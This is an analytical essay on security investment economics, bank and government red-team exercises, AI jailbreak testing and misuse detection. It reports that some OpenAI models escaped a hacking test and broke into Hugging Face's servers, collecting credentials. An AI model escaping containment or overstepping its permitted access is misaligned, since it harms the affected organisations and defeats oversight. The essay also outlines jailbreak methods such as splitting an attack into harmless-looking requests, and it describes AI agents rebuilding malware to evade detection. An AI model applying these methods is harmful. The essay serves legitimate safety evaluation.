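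Even a firm that bears its whole loss should not buy all the security it can. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm deciding how much extra to spend on protecting a set of information. An attack comes with probability t, and if the firm spends nothing extra, it succeeds with probability v. A successful attack costs the firm λ. With L standing for tλ, the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending a sum z lowers the attack's chance of success to S(z, v), so the firm's net gain is

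(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound.

A firm can spend the right amount on security and still suffer a breach. Suppose a breach would cost £10 million, the chance of an attack this year is 50%, and 40% of attacks would succeed. The expected loss is £2 million. Suppose also that spending £z on security lowers the success rate to 40%/(1 + z/£500,000). The first £500,000 then halves the success rate to 20% and saves £1 million. Another £500,000 would lower it only to 13.3% and save about £333,000. The best amount to spend is £500,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and it leaves the firm with a 10% chance of a £10 million breach.

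For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best sum to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The proof simplifies by assuming that the firm makes a single decision about a single threat, cares only about the average result, and cannot discourage attackers from trying. It also assumes that each extra pound buys less protection than the one before, and that no sum buys complete safety.

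The well-known 37% limit is also not general. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) presents functions that satisfy all of the model's conditions but make it worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition slightly relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. In these cases, spending enough removes nearly all of the danger. Willemson also sees no reason to think that either of the original families of functions describes a real threat. The firmer result is that the best amount to spend is always less than the expected loss.

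The model is more troubling when combined with Anderson's argument. If customers bear three-quarters of the £10 million, the firm's expected loss falls to £500,000, and in the example above it does best to spend nothing extra. AI developers may be in a similar position with fraud. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write to pensioners, the pensioners lose the money, while the developer risks some bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The model does not cover weapons, because Gordon and Loeb expressly excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets.

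Evidence from inside companies is mostly anecdotal. *Security Mindset* found that leaders' support for security, which it equates with incentives, best predicted how many security defects an organisation's software had. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect report without fixing the defect. Bonuses for managers who kept defects low and repairs quick also helped. Leaders who care about security may also hire better engineers, but the observation still fits Anderson's banks, where liability rules mattered more than budget size.

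The same author worked for a few organisations that treated a breach as a threat to their existence, and privately thought "TJX is up". TJX, an American retail group, had suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. A single share price is weak evidence about breaches in general. It also reflects only what investors expected the company to lose, not what customers lost when their data was stolen. The author complains that much of the loss from breaches falls on people who had no say in the company's security.

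### After the first success

The common slogan that defenders must succeed every time, while attackers need to succeed only once, describes the initial break-in fairly well but not the rest of an attack. Breaking in is rarely the attacker's aim. A bookkeeper's stolen password, for example, usually doesn't give access to the personnel database. The intruder has to explore the network, gain wider permissions, move to other machines and get the data out, and any of these steps may alert the defenders.

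Here the formula for repeated attempts favours the defenders. If the intruder needs ten steps and the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. At 20% per step, this rises to 89%. Defenders also know their network and can change it, while the intruder has to learn it along the way.

The weak assumption is again that the chances of detection are independent. Someone using an administrator's real account may look normal at every step, so ten chances to notice them may be little better than one. Verizon found that attackers have cut back on well-known intrusion tools such as Cobalt Strike, which defenders have learned to spot, and increasingly use the same remote-access programs as the staff. Detection evidently works well enough to make attackers change their methods, but the new methods are harder to spot. Detection also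 achieves very little if it comes at the tenth step, after the data has been taken. The Pentagon's intruders had access to its personnel records for about eight months.

A person misusing a chatbot does not have to move through a network. A swindler who wants one persuasive letter needs only one answer, so the slogan holds. Larger projects take more requests, which give the developer more chances to notice the misuse. The median user in Anthropic's data sought help with about 15 different attack techniques, and a few users sought help with 40 or 50. But the data covers only users Anthropic caught, and someone who asked a single careful question is less likely to be among them.

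## What red teams find in large organisations

Breach statistics show how attackers get in, but little about what they do next or why nobody stops them. Red-team exercises provide some of this information, because the testers keep notes and later review them with the defenders. Most of the reports stay secret. The few public accounts describe organisations that had money, staff and security software, but where the testers still reached most of their targets.

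### The stages of an exercise

British regulators have tested important financial firms in this way since 2014, through a programme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also request one. As in the European Central Bank's version, a small control group inside the firm runs the exercise in secret.

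Testers need permission before any attack, since breaking into a bank without it is a crime. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the firm to confirm to the regulator that it has legal contracts with the testers. The regulator and the firm also agree on which services would do the most harm if they failed, which systems support them, and what the testers should try to show they could do, such as copying data or disabling a system. The testers work on live systems, so the control group can halt them at any time.

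One outside company writes the scenarios and has to consider dishonest employees and compromised suppliers as well as outside attackers. A second company carries them out, trying to capture "flags" that represent the imagined attackers' goals. Real intruders may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law, so when the testers make slow progress, the control group can give them a "leg up" to the next phase. Otherwise, the testers could spend the whole test on one strong barrier at the edge of the network and never examine anything behind it.

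Afterwards the testers report how far they got and what they could have done with more time, and they interview the defenders to rate them. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator tracks the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. The exercise itself takes nine to 12 months on average. There is no pass mark, but a firm may still want a flattering result. The testers must therefore tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of leaving weak systems out of the test, tipping off its analysts or pressing for a more favourable report.

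The last stage is a retest. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses American weapons and military networks, favours a "find-fix-verify" cycle, in which testers demonstrate an attack, support the repair, then return to check that the repair works.

### SILENTSHIELD

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has legal authority to test federal agencies without warning them. In 2023 it spent about eight months assessing a large civilian agency, which it has not named. Its red team imitated a foreign state's hackers for the first five months, then worked with the agency's defenders for the other three. CISA published an account, written with the agency, in July 2024.

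The team got in through a web server with a known vulnerability, which the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team told its contacts at the agency immediately, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. In the meantime, about two weeks after the break-in, somebody published attack code for the same flaw. CISA also found that an unknown outsider had exploited it. The agency never investigated the affected servers thoroughly, so the patch blocked that way in but did not remove the intruders already inside.

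The server was in a part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system. Using a weak administrator password left in an old backup file, the team gained access to much of this part, including sensitive databases that it could reach for months. It had no valid passwords for the larger Windows network, so it sent deceptive emails to employees who often dealt with the public, and one of them opened a malicious file. The team then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had broad privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years.

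With these accounts and others it captured, the team took control of the entire Windows network. That included the "tier zero" systems, which manage access to everything else but had no noticeable extra protection. The team then used the agency's trusted connections to reach a computer in another federal organisation. CISA notes that audits rarely cover such routes, partly because the networks have different owners.

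Once it had met its goals, the team switched to a wider and often cruder set of methods to see whether anyone would notice. One of its programs had a bug and sent out eight gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and no tool flagged this as unusual. After five months the team gave up waiting and told the security operations centre what it had been doing.

The agency had detected many signs of the intrusion. Its security software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing file, but the analysts' daily routine did not always include reading those alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange network traffic without the security operations centre knowing. The red team could watch them investigate, and moved its tools elsewhere. The agency's forensic specialists wrote a report on the first break-in that left out both the administrators' investigation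 and the red team's spread to other machines.

CISA drew four lessons from the exercise, and the one about bureaucracy and decentralised teams explains most of these lapses. The technical staff belonged to separate groups with different tools. Analysts depended on other teams to install new detection rules, and several groups shared responsibility for a single monitoring program. The defenders did not watch one type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was watching it.

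The agency also had too few internal barriers, so almost any server could contact any other. It kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days and moved some useful records into storage before anyone had analysed them. Its detection rules targeted particular known tools. The defenders were used to catching their internal red team, whose habits they knew, and a new attacker with different habits got past nearly all the rules. An AI developer that tunes its safeguards against its own testers' jailbreaks could make the same mistake.

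Ordinary precautions slowed the team down. The Solaris passwords did not work on the Windows network, so the team had to start again with phishing. A system for managing accounts blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials, though the team found accounts that were not enrolled in it. On some Solaris servers, a password change locked the team out until it stole another password.

The agency later rebuilt clusters of servers from scratch and removed over 30% of its service accounts, which are for programs rather than people. CISA also reports measurably faster responses during the three months of joint work, but gives no figures.

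### A better-defended target

A second CISA exercise shows that active defenders can stop some attacks. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months, requested by an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The red team began by sending phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product that the red team did not know about stopped both. The team later used stolen data to try to guess the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed with every one.

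The red team got in through a hidden control program on a web server. The program was probably left over from an earlier scheme in which the organisation had invited outsiders to look for flaws, which suggests that testing can itself create a way in.

CISA reported the weakness officially, and the organisation's defenders began to hunt for intruders. Over several weeks they expelled the red team from all but four machines. The team still reached some sensitive systems, but never reached the equipment that runs the physical infrastructure. The organisation eventually asked its defenders to stand down so that the exercise could continue.

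The defenders did much worse on the Windows network, where they had no good way of spotting misused accounts. Near the end, the red team deliberately set off 13 events that should have provoked a response. One was the creation of a powerful new account, but someone had switched off the alert for it. In another, the team ran fake ransomware on nine employees' computers. Two employees reported it, and five probably just restarted their machines.

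### British financial firms

These two organisations may not be typical, since CISA may have chosen to write about them because their failures were instructive. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) pools the results of 13 tests on banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per firm. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the Bank does not report how many attempts failed, and the stages of attack it describes start with steps as small as collecting employees' names from public sources.

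The kinds of weakness are more informative, and most would have been familiar to the SILENTSHIELD team. Firms allowed weak passwords and stored some in plain text. They gave accounts more permissions than necessary and failed to separate critical systems from the rest of the network. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

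The same firms rated themselves highly on threat intelligence, the work of finding out who might attack and how. They scored above their own targets in all four areas assessed, and most firms considered day-to-day intelligence operations their strongest area. Firms have to show evidence to an outside provider, who challenges the scores. High scores do not strictly contradict the test results, because a bank can know a great deal about a criminal group and still leave passwords in a spreadsheet. But a board that saw only the scores would get a much more favourable impression than one that also read the testers' report.

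Several problems recur in the Bank of England's reports from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 the Bank called weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue", and it has listed poor separation of networks in every report since. Badly kept passwords and gaps in monitoring also appear in all three years, as do job advertisements that reveal too much to attackers about a firm's technology. Missing multi-factor authentication was a common gap in 2023 and 2024. The Bank did not list it among the weaknesses for 2025 but still recommends the measure. In 2024 the Bank also found that some firms could not contain the testers even after detecting them.

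The reports don't show whether firms ignore what the testers tell them, because they are anonymous and each covers a different round of tests. If 13 firms have the same weak passwords that 13 others had the year before, the new firms have not necessarily ignored any earlier warning. Apparent progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. Threat-intelligence operations were among the lowest-scoring areas in 2023 and 2024 and the highest in 2025, which could mean that firms improved or that regulators tested better ones.

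The 2023 report also lists defences that worked. Strong passwords resisted the testers' attempts to crack them, employees promptly reported fake phishing campaigns, and some firms removed the testers from their systems before they could affect an important service. Firms that had configured their basic systems securely disrupted the less sophisticated attacks.

### Do the tests reduce losses?

There is very little evidence on whether an organisation loses less to attackers after a red-team exercise. Comparing tested and untested firms would mislead, because regulators pick important firms for CBEST. If 10% of firms suffered a serious breach each year and testing halved that rate, a randomised trial would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 13 tests a year, CBEST would take about 33 years to test that many.

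The closest thing to before-and-after evidence comes from the American military, which tests the same commands repeatedly. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E's red teams reported that some beginner and intermediate attacks worked less often than before. Many simple methods that had succeeded in 2014 failed in 2015, according to Federal News Network. DOT&E analysed exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 and found that defenders had become better at detecting red teams. By fiscal 2018, red teams more often needed extra time to reach their objectives.

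Better defence is only one explanation for this. DOT&E also blamed the red teams' lack of time to prepare, and in the same year many of their most expert members left for commercial jobs with higher pay or less travel. A tired team that has lost its best people will find any network harder to enter. DOT&E also warned that its red teams were less capable than the most advanced real attackers, so a good result could give commanders false confidence.

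Even if the improvement was real, it was in test results. DOT&E did not measure whether foreign spies stole less, and it estimated in 2018 that defences were not improving faster than attackers' capabilities. Its other annual reports contain similar findings. In one, DOT&E found that defences were improving but still too weak to stop red teams from getting in and operating undetected. In another, it gave its own testing programme part of the credit for improvements but concluded that defences continued to fall behind. DOT&E has some interest in crediting its own tests, but it had little reason to invent the finding that defences were falling behind. More encouragingly, it has found that red teams struggle to disrupt missions when well-trained people actively defend a network built on zero-trust ideas.

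Sceptics of CBEST tests have a reasonable case. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms' defences to be tested continuously as well, with some of that testing automated. A harsher critic could argue that the tests are useless because they find the same weaknesses year after year.

Red teaming's harsher critics blame the tests when organisations fail to fix the flaws found. One major American command told its superiors about the vulnerabilities that testers had found, made them a top priority and fixed all of them within 60 days, and the testers confirmed the repairs. Elsewhere in the Defense Department, similar tests achieved far less. In 2012, the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) found that military organisations were not effectively correcting the flaws that red teams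 reported. More than seven years later, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that repairs were still inconsistent. US Southern Command, for example, sent the auditors evidence of work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities. Some organisations had not worked out what a flaw meant for their mission or set aside resources to fix it, and some had not passed the red team's report to the people concerned. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure that repairs happened.

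The problem continued after that audit. DoW OIG (2026), the same office under the department's new name, reviewed 12 of its reports from March 2019 to May 2026 and found recurring trouble with scanning for vulnerabilities, mitigating them and installing updates on time. Those reports cover the handling of vulnerabilities in general, not just those that red teams find.

Even if the organisation, not the red team, is to blame when a problem goes unfixed, finding that problem was not worth the money. It also matters what the organisation fixes. Changing one exposed password does little if employees keep saving passwords in shared files, so the Bank of England urges firms to look for the causes behind individual findings.

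CISA's infrastructure case shows that a repair can fail even when management supports it. The organisation's security staff had warned management about outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk. After an outsider in the flaw-finding scheme broke in through that software, management supported a fix. The staff installed a firewall to protect the server but set it to record attacks without blocking them. They never properly tested the fix, and CISA's red team found the server still vulnerable.

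## What red teams find in AI models

To test a model for misuse, an AI developer has people or programs try to get its help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and learns which attempts work. In 2024 and 2025, testers could get past a leading model's safeguards in ten minutes, while the best-defended models now withstand many hours of attempts by experts. Nobody has built a model that is immune to jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that doing so is probably impossible.

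### How a misuse test works

Testers first choose which harms to look for, and this choice largely determines what they find. Developers concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where a single success could do the most damage. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that published only the biological result would make the model look far safer than it is.

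Red teams need jailbreaking skill to get past a model's refusals and subject expertise, such as in biology, to tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one. One person may not have both. OpenAI says AISI's team had both when it tested the company's biological safeguards. Programs do much of the repetitive work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes AISI's red team asking a model how to make something lethal at home. The model refused, so the team's algorithm sent it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe.

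The attacker can also be another language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, describes an automated attacker, built from a model without safeguards, that tries to get Fable to carry out cyberattacks. When a safeguard blocks the attacker, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files on a practice machine, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

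Testers have to limit their effort, since they could otherwise go on forever. Anthropic's automated attacker can call the model 400 times. AISI counts hours of expert work, and the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attack would cost in dollars. Access matters too. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off some defences so that AISI could attack others separately. Like the "leg up" in a British bank test, this help saves time, but it makes the testers' hours a poor guide to how long an attacker without it would need.

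Someone then has to grade the answers. A model can agree to help but give useless advice, so AISI warns that compliance does not necessarily indicate danger. Automated graders also make mistakes. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) had three judge models vote on every apparent success.

The industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of one in summer 2026, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily other people could find it. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests.

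Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, outside testers' findings contribute to that decision, but the company runs most of the tests itself. Anthropic can also release a model with stricter filters. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors, so Anthropic set the model's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless.

### Expert time to a jailbreak

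AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, but it did not say how many systems that was. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Breaking safeguards had become harder, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

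This fortyfold increase is encouraging, but it comes from two unnamed systems, and some of it may reflect a difference between developers rather than progress over time. AISI's other results make that plausible, because basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas, and AISI found much less progress against other harms and on open-weight models.

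AISI found only a weak correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It used attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public contest in which people competed to make AI models break their rules, and compared how often they worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Because AISI selected the attacks from the contest, the success rates can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often an ordinary contestant succeeded. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. That fits its other findings, but a weak correlation with capability is not in itself evidence that effort matters.

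Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Jailbreaking the model in *State of Jailbreaks* took only ten minutes on topics outside biology, so developers may have begun to extend their strongest defences to hacking, but the two tests are too different to be sure.

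FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model for less than about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were jailbroken. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, which implies that the weakest model could be jailbroken for roughly $140 or less. Misusers will choose that model, so the strongest developer's safeguards protect the public only to the extent that its model can do things the others cannot.

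GPT-5.6 Sol did well in this test even though the model without its safeguards is fairly easy to fool. It refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also runs classifiers around its models, and these probably stopped much of what GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered. In addition, occasional compliance falls well short of a jailbreak that works reliably. The refusal rate of the model alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe the whole product is.

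### The tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card gives more detail than most summaries of this kind. The company reran its automated attacker on several models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It also reported cyber tests by three outside organisations:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
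| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code test | Automated attacks on 24 scenarios with a known flaw | Fable found flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, but produced no working exploit |
| Gray Swan, question test | Automated attacks with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and to none of the harmful ones |

Dual-use questions are ones both attackers and defenders have reason to ask. When a classifier blocks a request, most versions of Fable 5.1 pass it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, so an attacker still gets some help. The safeguards are meant to withhold only the additional help Fable could give.

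Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed all the requests. In ten of the cases, the testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, such as repairing a flaw or explaining how flaws of that type work, and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a second, less capable model supplied the crucial steps.

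These four cases are more serious than the summary in the table suggests. Fable broke no rule, but the testers built exploits partly with its help. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable. If so, Fable gave the testers little that they could not get elsewhere, but the system card reports no test of this. All the exploits targeted publicly documented vulnerabilities, which limits the harm, but the cases do not show whether the same method would work for flaws that only a very capable model can find.

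### What a clean result shows

If testers make 300 attempts at random and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, which is called the 95% upper bound. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so for Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions it is about 3%. To lower it to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

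A patient attacker is likely to succeed even if only 1% of attempts work. If each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 500 more will succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

A similar calculation works for time. Suppose a team as skilled as Trajectory Labs needs T hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and is equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance of finding nothing in 74 hours is e^(−74/T), which is 5% when T is about 25. The test is therefore good evidence that such a team would need more than 25 hours on average. But the team would still find nothing almost half the time if the true average were 100 hours, which is how much five criminals working full time put in over half a week.

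Both calculations are optimistic because they assume a fixed 1% chance per attempt, whereas a real attacker can learn from each refusal. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack and covered 7,826 harmful aims. The models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses caused most of the remaining failures, so a test of 300 fixed prompts would have missed much of the danger. However, a developer can close real users' accounts after too many suspicious attempts, an obstacle that testers often avoid.

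Fable 5 showed that safeguards can fail even after doing well in tests. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet, having doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards and had Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

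Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. This is good reason to think the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. But Anthropic's tests had not given the government enough confidence to ignore the report, and officials had no agreed scale of severity for judging whether it mattered.

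A clean result also applies only to the version the testers attacked. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 ten weeks after publishing the model's system card, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A British bank's red-team exercise takes far longer than ten weeks, so AI developers could not copy its timetable.

### A branch of cybersecurity or security theatre?

Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to follow cybersecurity procedure because they think the testers skip much of the work. They cite a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the parties agree on goals and rules, or described scanning the system to map its parts or analysing which vulnerabilities were worth attacking. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none described a team attacking an AI component.

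On this view, each field tests half of the system, but a real attacker will use whichever half is weaker. For example, Anthropic offers vetted organisations Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Someone who cannot jailbreak Fable might steal a Mythos customer's password instead, and a team that only writes prompts would not find out whether that works.

The review is weaker evidence about companies than about researchers. A university group that attacks a public chatbot has no client to agree rules with, and researchers may not report all their preparations in a paper. AISI's work with OpenAI, which involved negotiated access and focused on biological misuse, looks much like a pre-engagement stage. A better criticism is that much jailbreak research aims for small gains in success rates without checking whether an attacker could find the same information by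 searching the web.

Opponents of the merger argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. They add that cybersecurity has unpatchable flaws of its own, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block particular attacks on such flaws where they can and add other layers of defence. These points answer the objection about structure, but they do not show that cyber specialists would be good at attacking models.

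In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether AI red-teaming was "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They found that published exercises varied widely in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterwards. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theater. Three of the five authors, Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The two positions are compatible, since borrowing a stricter procedure is a reasonable remedy if the trouble is that "red-teaming" can mean almost anything.

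The charge that red teaming is theatre is too strong for the best current tests, because a procedure that finds a hundredfold difference in attack costs between models is measuring something real. The charge is fairer when applied to how developers report their tests. The system card describes Trajectory Labs' tasks, hours and partial successes, so a reader can dispute Anthropic's interpretation. For 10a Labs, it gives little more than a number of prompts and a favourable verdict, so a reader can hardly tell how skilled or diligent the testers were.

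Social harms are the hardest to fit into a cybersecurity procedure. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, just as testers of weapons safeguards should consult chemists or virologists. Some of these harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely user, are not misuse. Fraud and harassment are misuse, but a hacker's skills are of limited use in testing for them. A penetration tester can check whether an exploit runs, but a fraud investigator would be better at judging whether a letter would deceive a pensioner. Tests for these harms can follow cybersecurity procedure, but they also need testers from other fields.

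### What carries over

The use of independent testers carries over well from cybersecurity to AI, where it matters at least as much. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs and then decided for itself whether the reported breaks counted. It may have decided correctly, but Ross Anderson's warning about makers who choose their own evaluators applies. British bank testers must tell the regulator if a firm presses them for a more favourable report. The nearest equivalent for Fable 5 was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, it found them extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's comparison is also useful because a developer whose model broke cheaply would have had little incentive to publish that.

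AI red teams only partly follow the cybersecurity practice of imitating realistic adversaries. AISI imitates a determined expert, which is sensible for weapons, but most scammers are less skilled and less persistent. When a developer switches off account enforcement for the testers, they can find holes in the filters but can't learn whether the developer's analysts would have noticed the testers. Testing through ordinary paid accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, would be closer to what SILENTSHIELD did, but it would take longer because the developer might ban the testers.

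Retesting is easier for AI companies than for most organisations. CISA's infrastructure case shows how a repair can fail because nobody tested it properly, whereas an AI developer can replay every known jailbreak against each new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. SILENTSHIELD showed that defences tuned to familiar attacks can miss new ones, so the new rounds of automated attacks that OpenAI also ran are more informative than the replays.

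The power to delay a release could be the most valuable of these features. A bank already depends on its network and cannot postpone it, so it has to weigh its red team's findings against the demands of daily business. An AI developer can hold a model back until the repairs pass a retest. OpenAI used a related power when it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its security requirements. Managers or the state made the decision in that case and in the suspension of Fable 5. Outside testers can advise against a release, but a developer racing its competitors has a strong reason to overrule them.

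## How blue teams detect misuse

Testing before release does not find every jailbreak, so AI developers also have to monitor how people use the model afterwards. Companies have long monitored their networks for intruders in a similar way, but they often notice one weeks late or learn about it from somebody else.

### Following an alert

Detection begins with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs, opened files and network connections. Monitoring software searches these logs using rules and anomaly models. A rule flags activity that defenders already know is suspicious, such as a word processor issuing system commands. An anomaly model learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags departures from it, such as an accountant downloading 40,000 files at three in the morning. Anomaly models can catch some attacks that no rule covers, but they also flag honest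 employees who do something unusual.

Attackers can test their tools against detection rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the software until it was no longer recognised. A new rule used to force attackers into slow and expensive rework, but this group had automated most of it.

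An analyst first triages each alert, deciding whether it is probably a false positive and, if not, how urgent it is. An investigator then examines what else the same account or machine did, to work out how the intruder got in and how far the intrusion has spread. In the last stage, containment, staff disconnect machines, cancel passwords and close the way in. Partial containment may achieve little. In SILENTSHIELD, the agency patched the server that the red team had come through, but the team stayed inside the network.

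An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went through all these stages. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face uses language models for triage, and it found the break-in by connecting several signals the models had picked out. Staff then closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alerting system so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

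Five days after that account appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The case was therefore not AI misuse, but the defenders didn't know that and had to respond as they would to a criminal.

Elastic, which sells monitoring software, later matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules it already offered. It has a commercial interest in doing so, and a rule is useful only if somebody acts on the alert. Still, the comparison supports the idea that an unusual attacker may use ordinary methods, each leaving a trace that looks minor by itself.

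The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches for clients, advises defenders to look for connections between alerts instead of reviewing them one at a time. It also warns against ignoring minor alerts. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. The median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an alert about a trivial infection may be the only warning before a ransomware attack.

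### How long intruders go unnoticed

In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs, usually under false identities. These workers are more like people who misuse AI than other intruders are, because the company gave them access. Intrusions involving a stealthy program called Brickstorm lasted 393 days on average. Since organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, many victims could no longer find out how the intruder had got in.

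Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share rises to 44%, because a gang has to reveal itself to demand a ransom. These announcements shorten the median time to detection, even though the defenders did not find the breach themselves.

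Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to more espionage and North Korean cases, which take longer to find, so the rise does not necessarily mean that defenders got worse. The figures cover only organisations that called in Mandiant and, like other breach counts, leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true typical detection time is probably longer than two weeks.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

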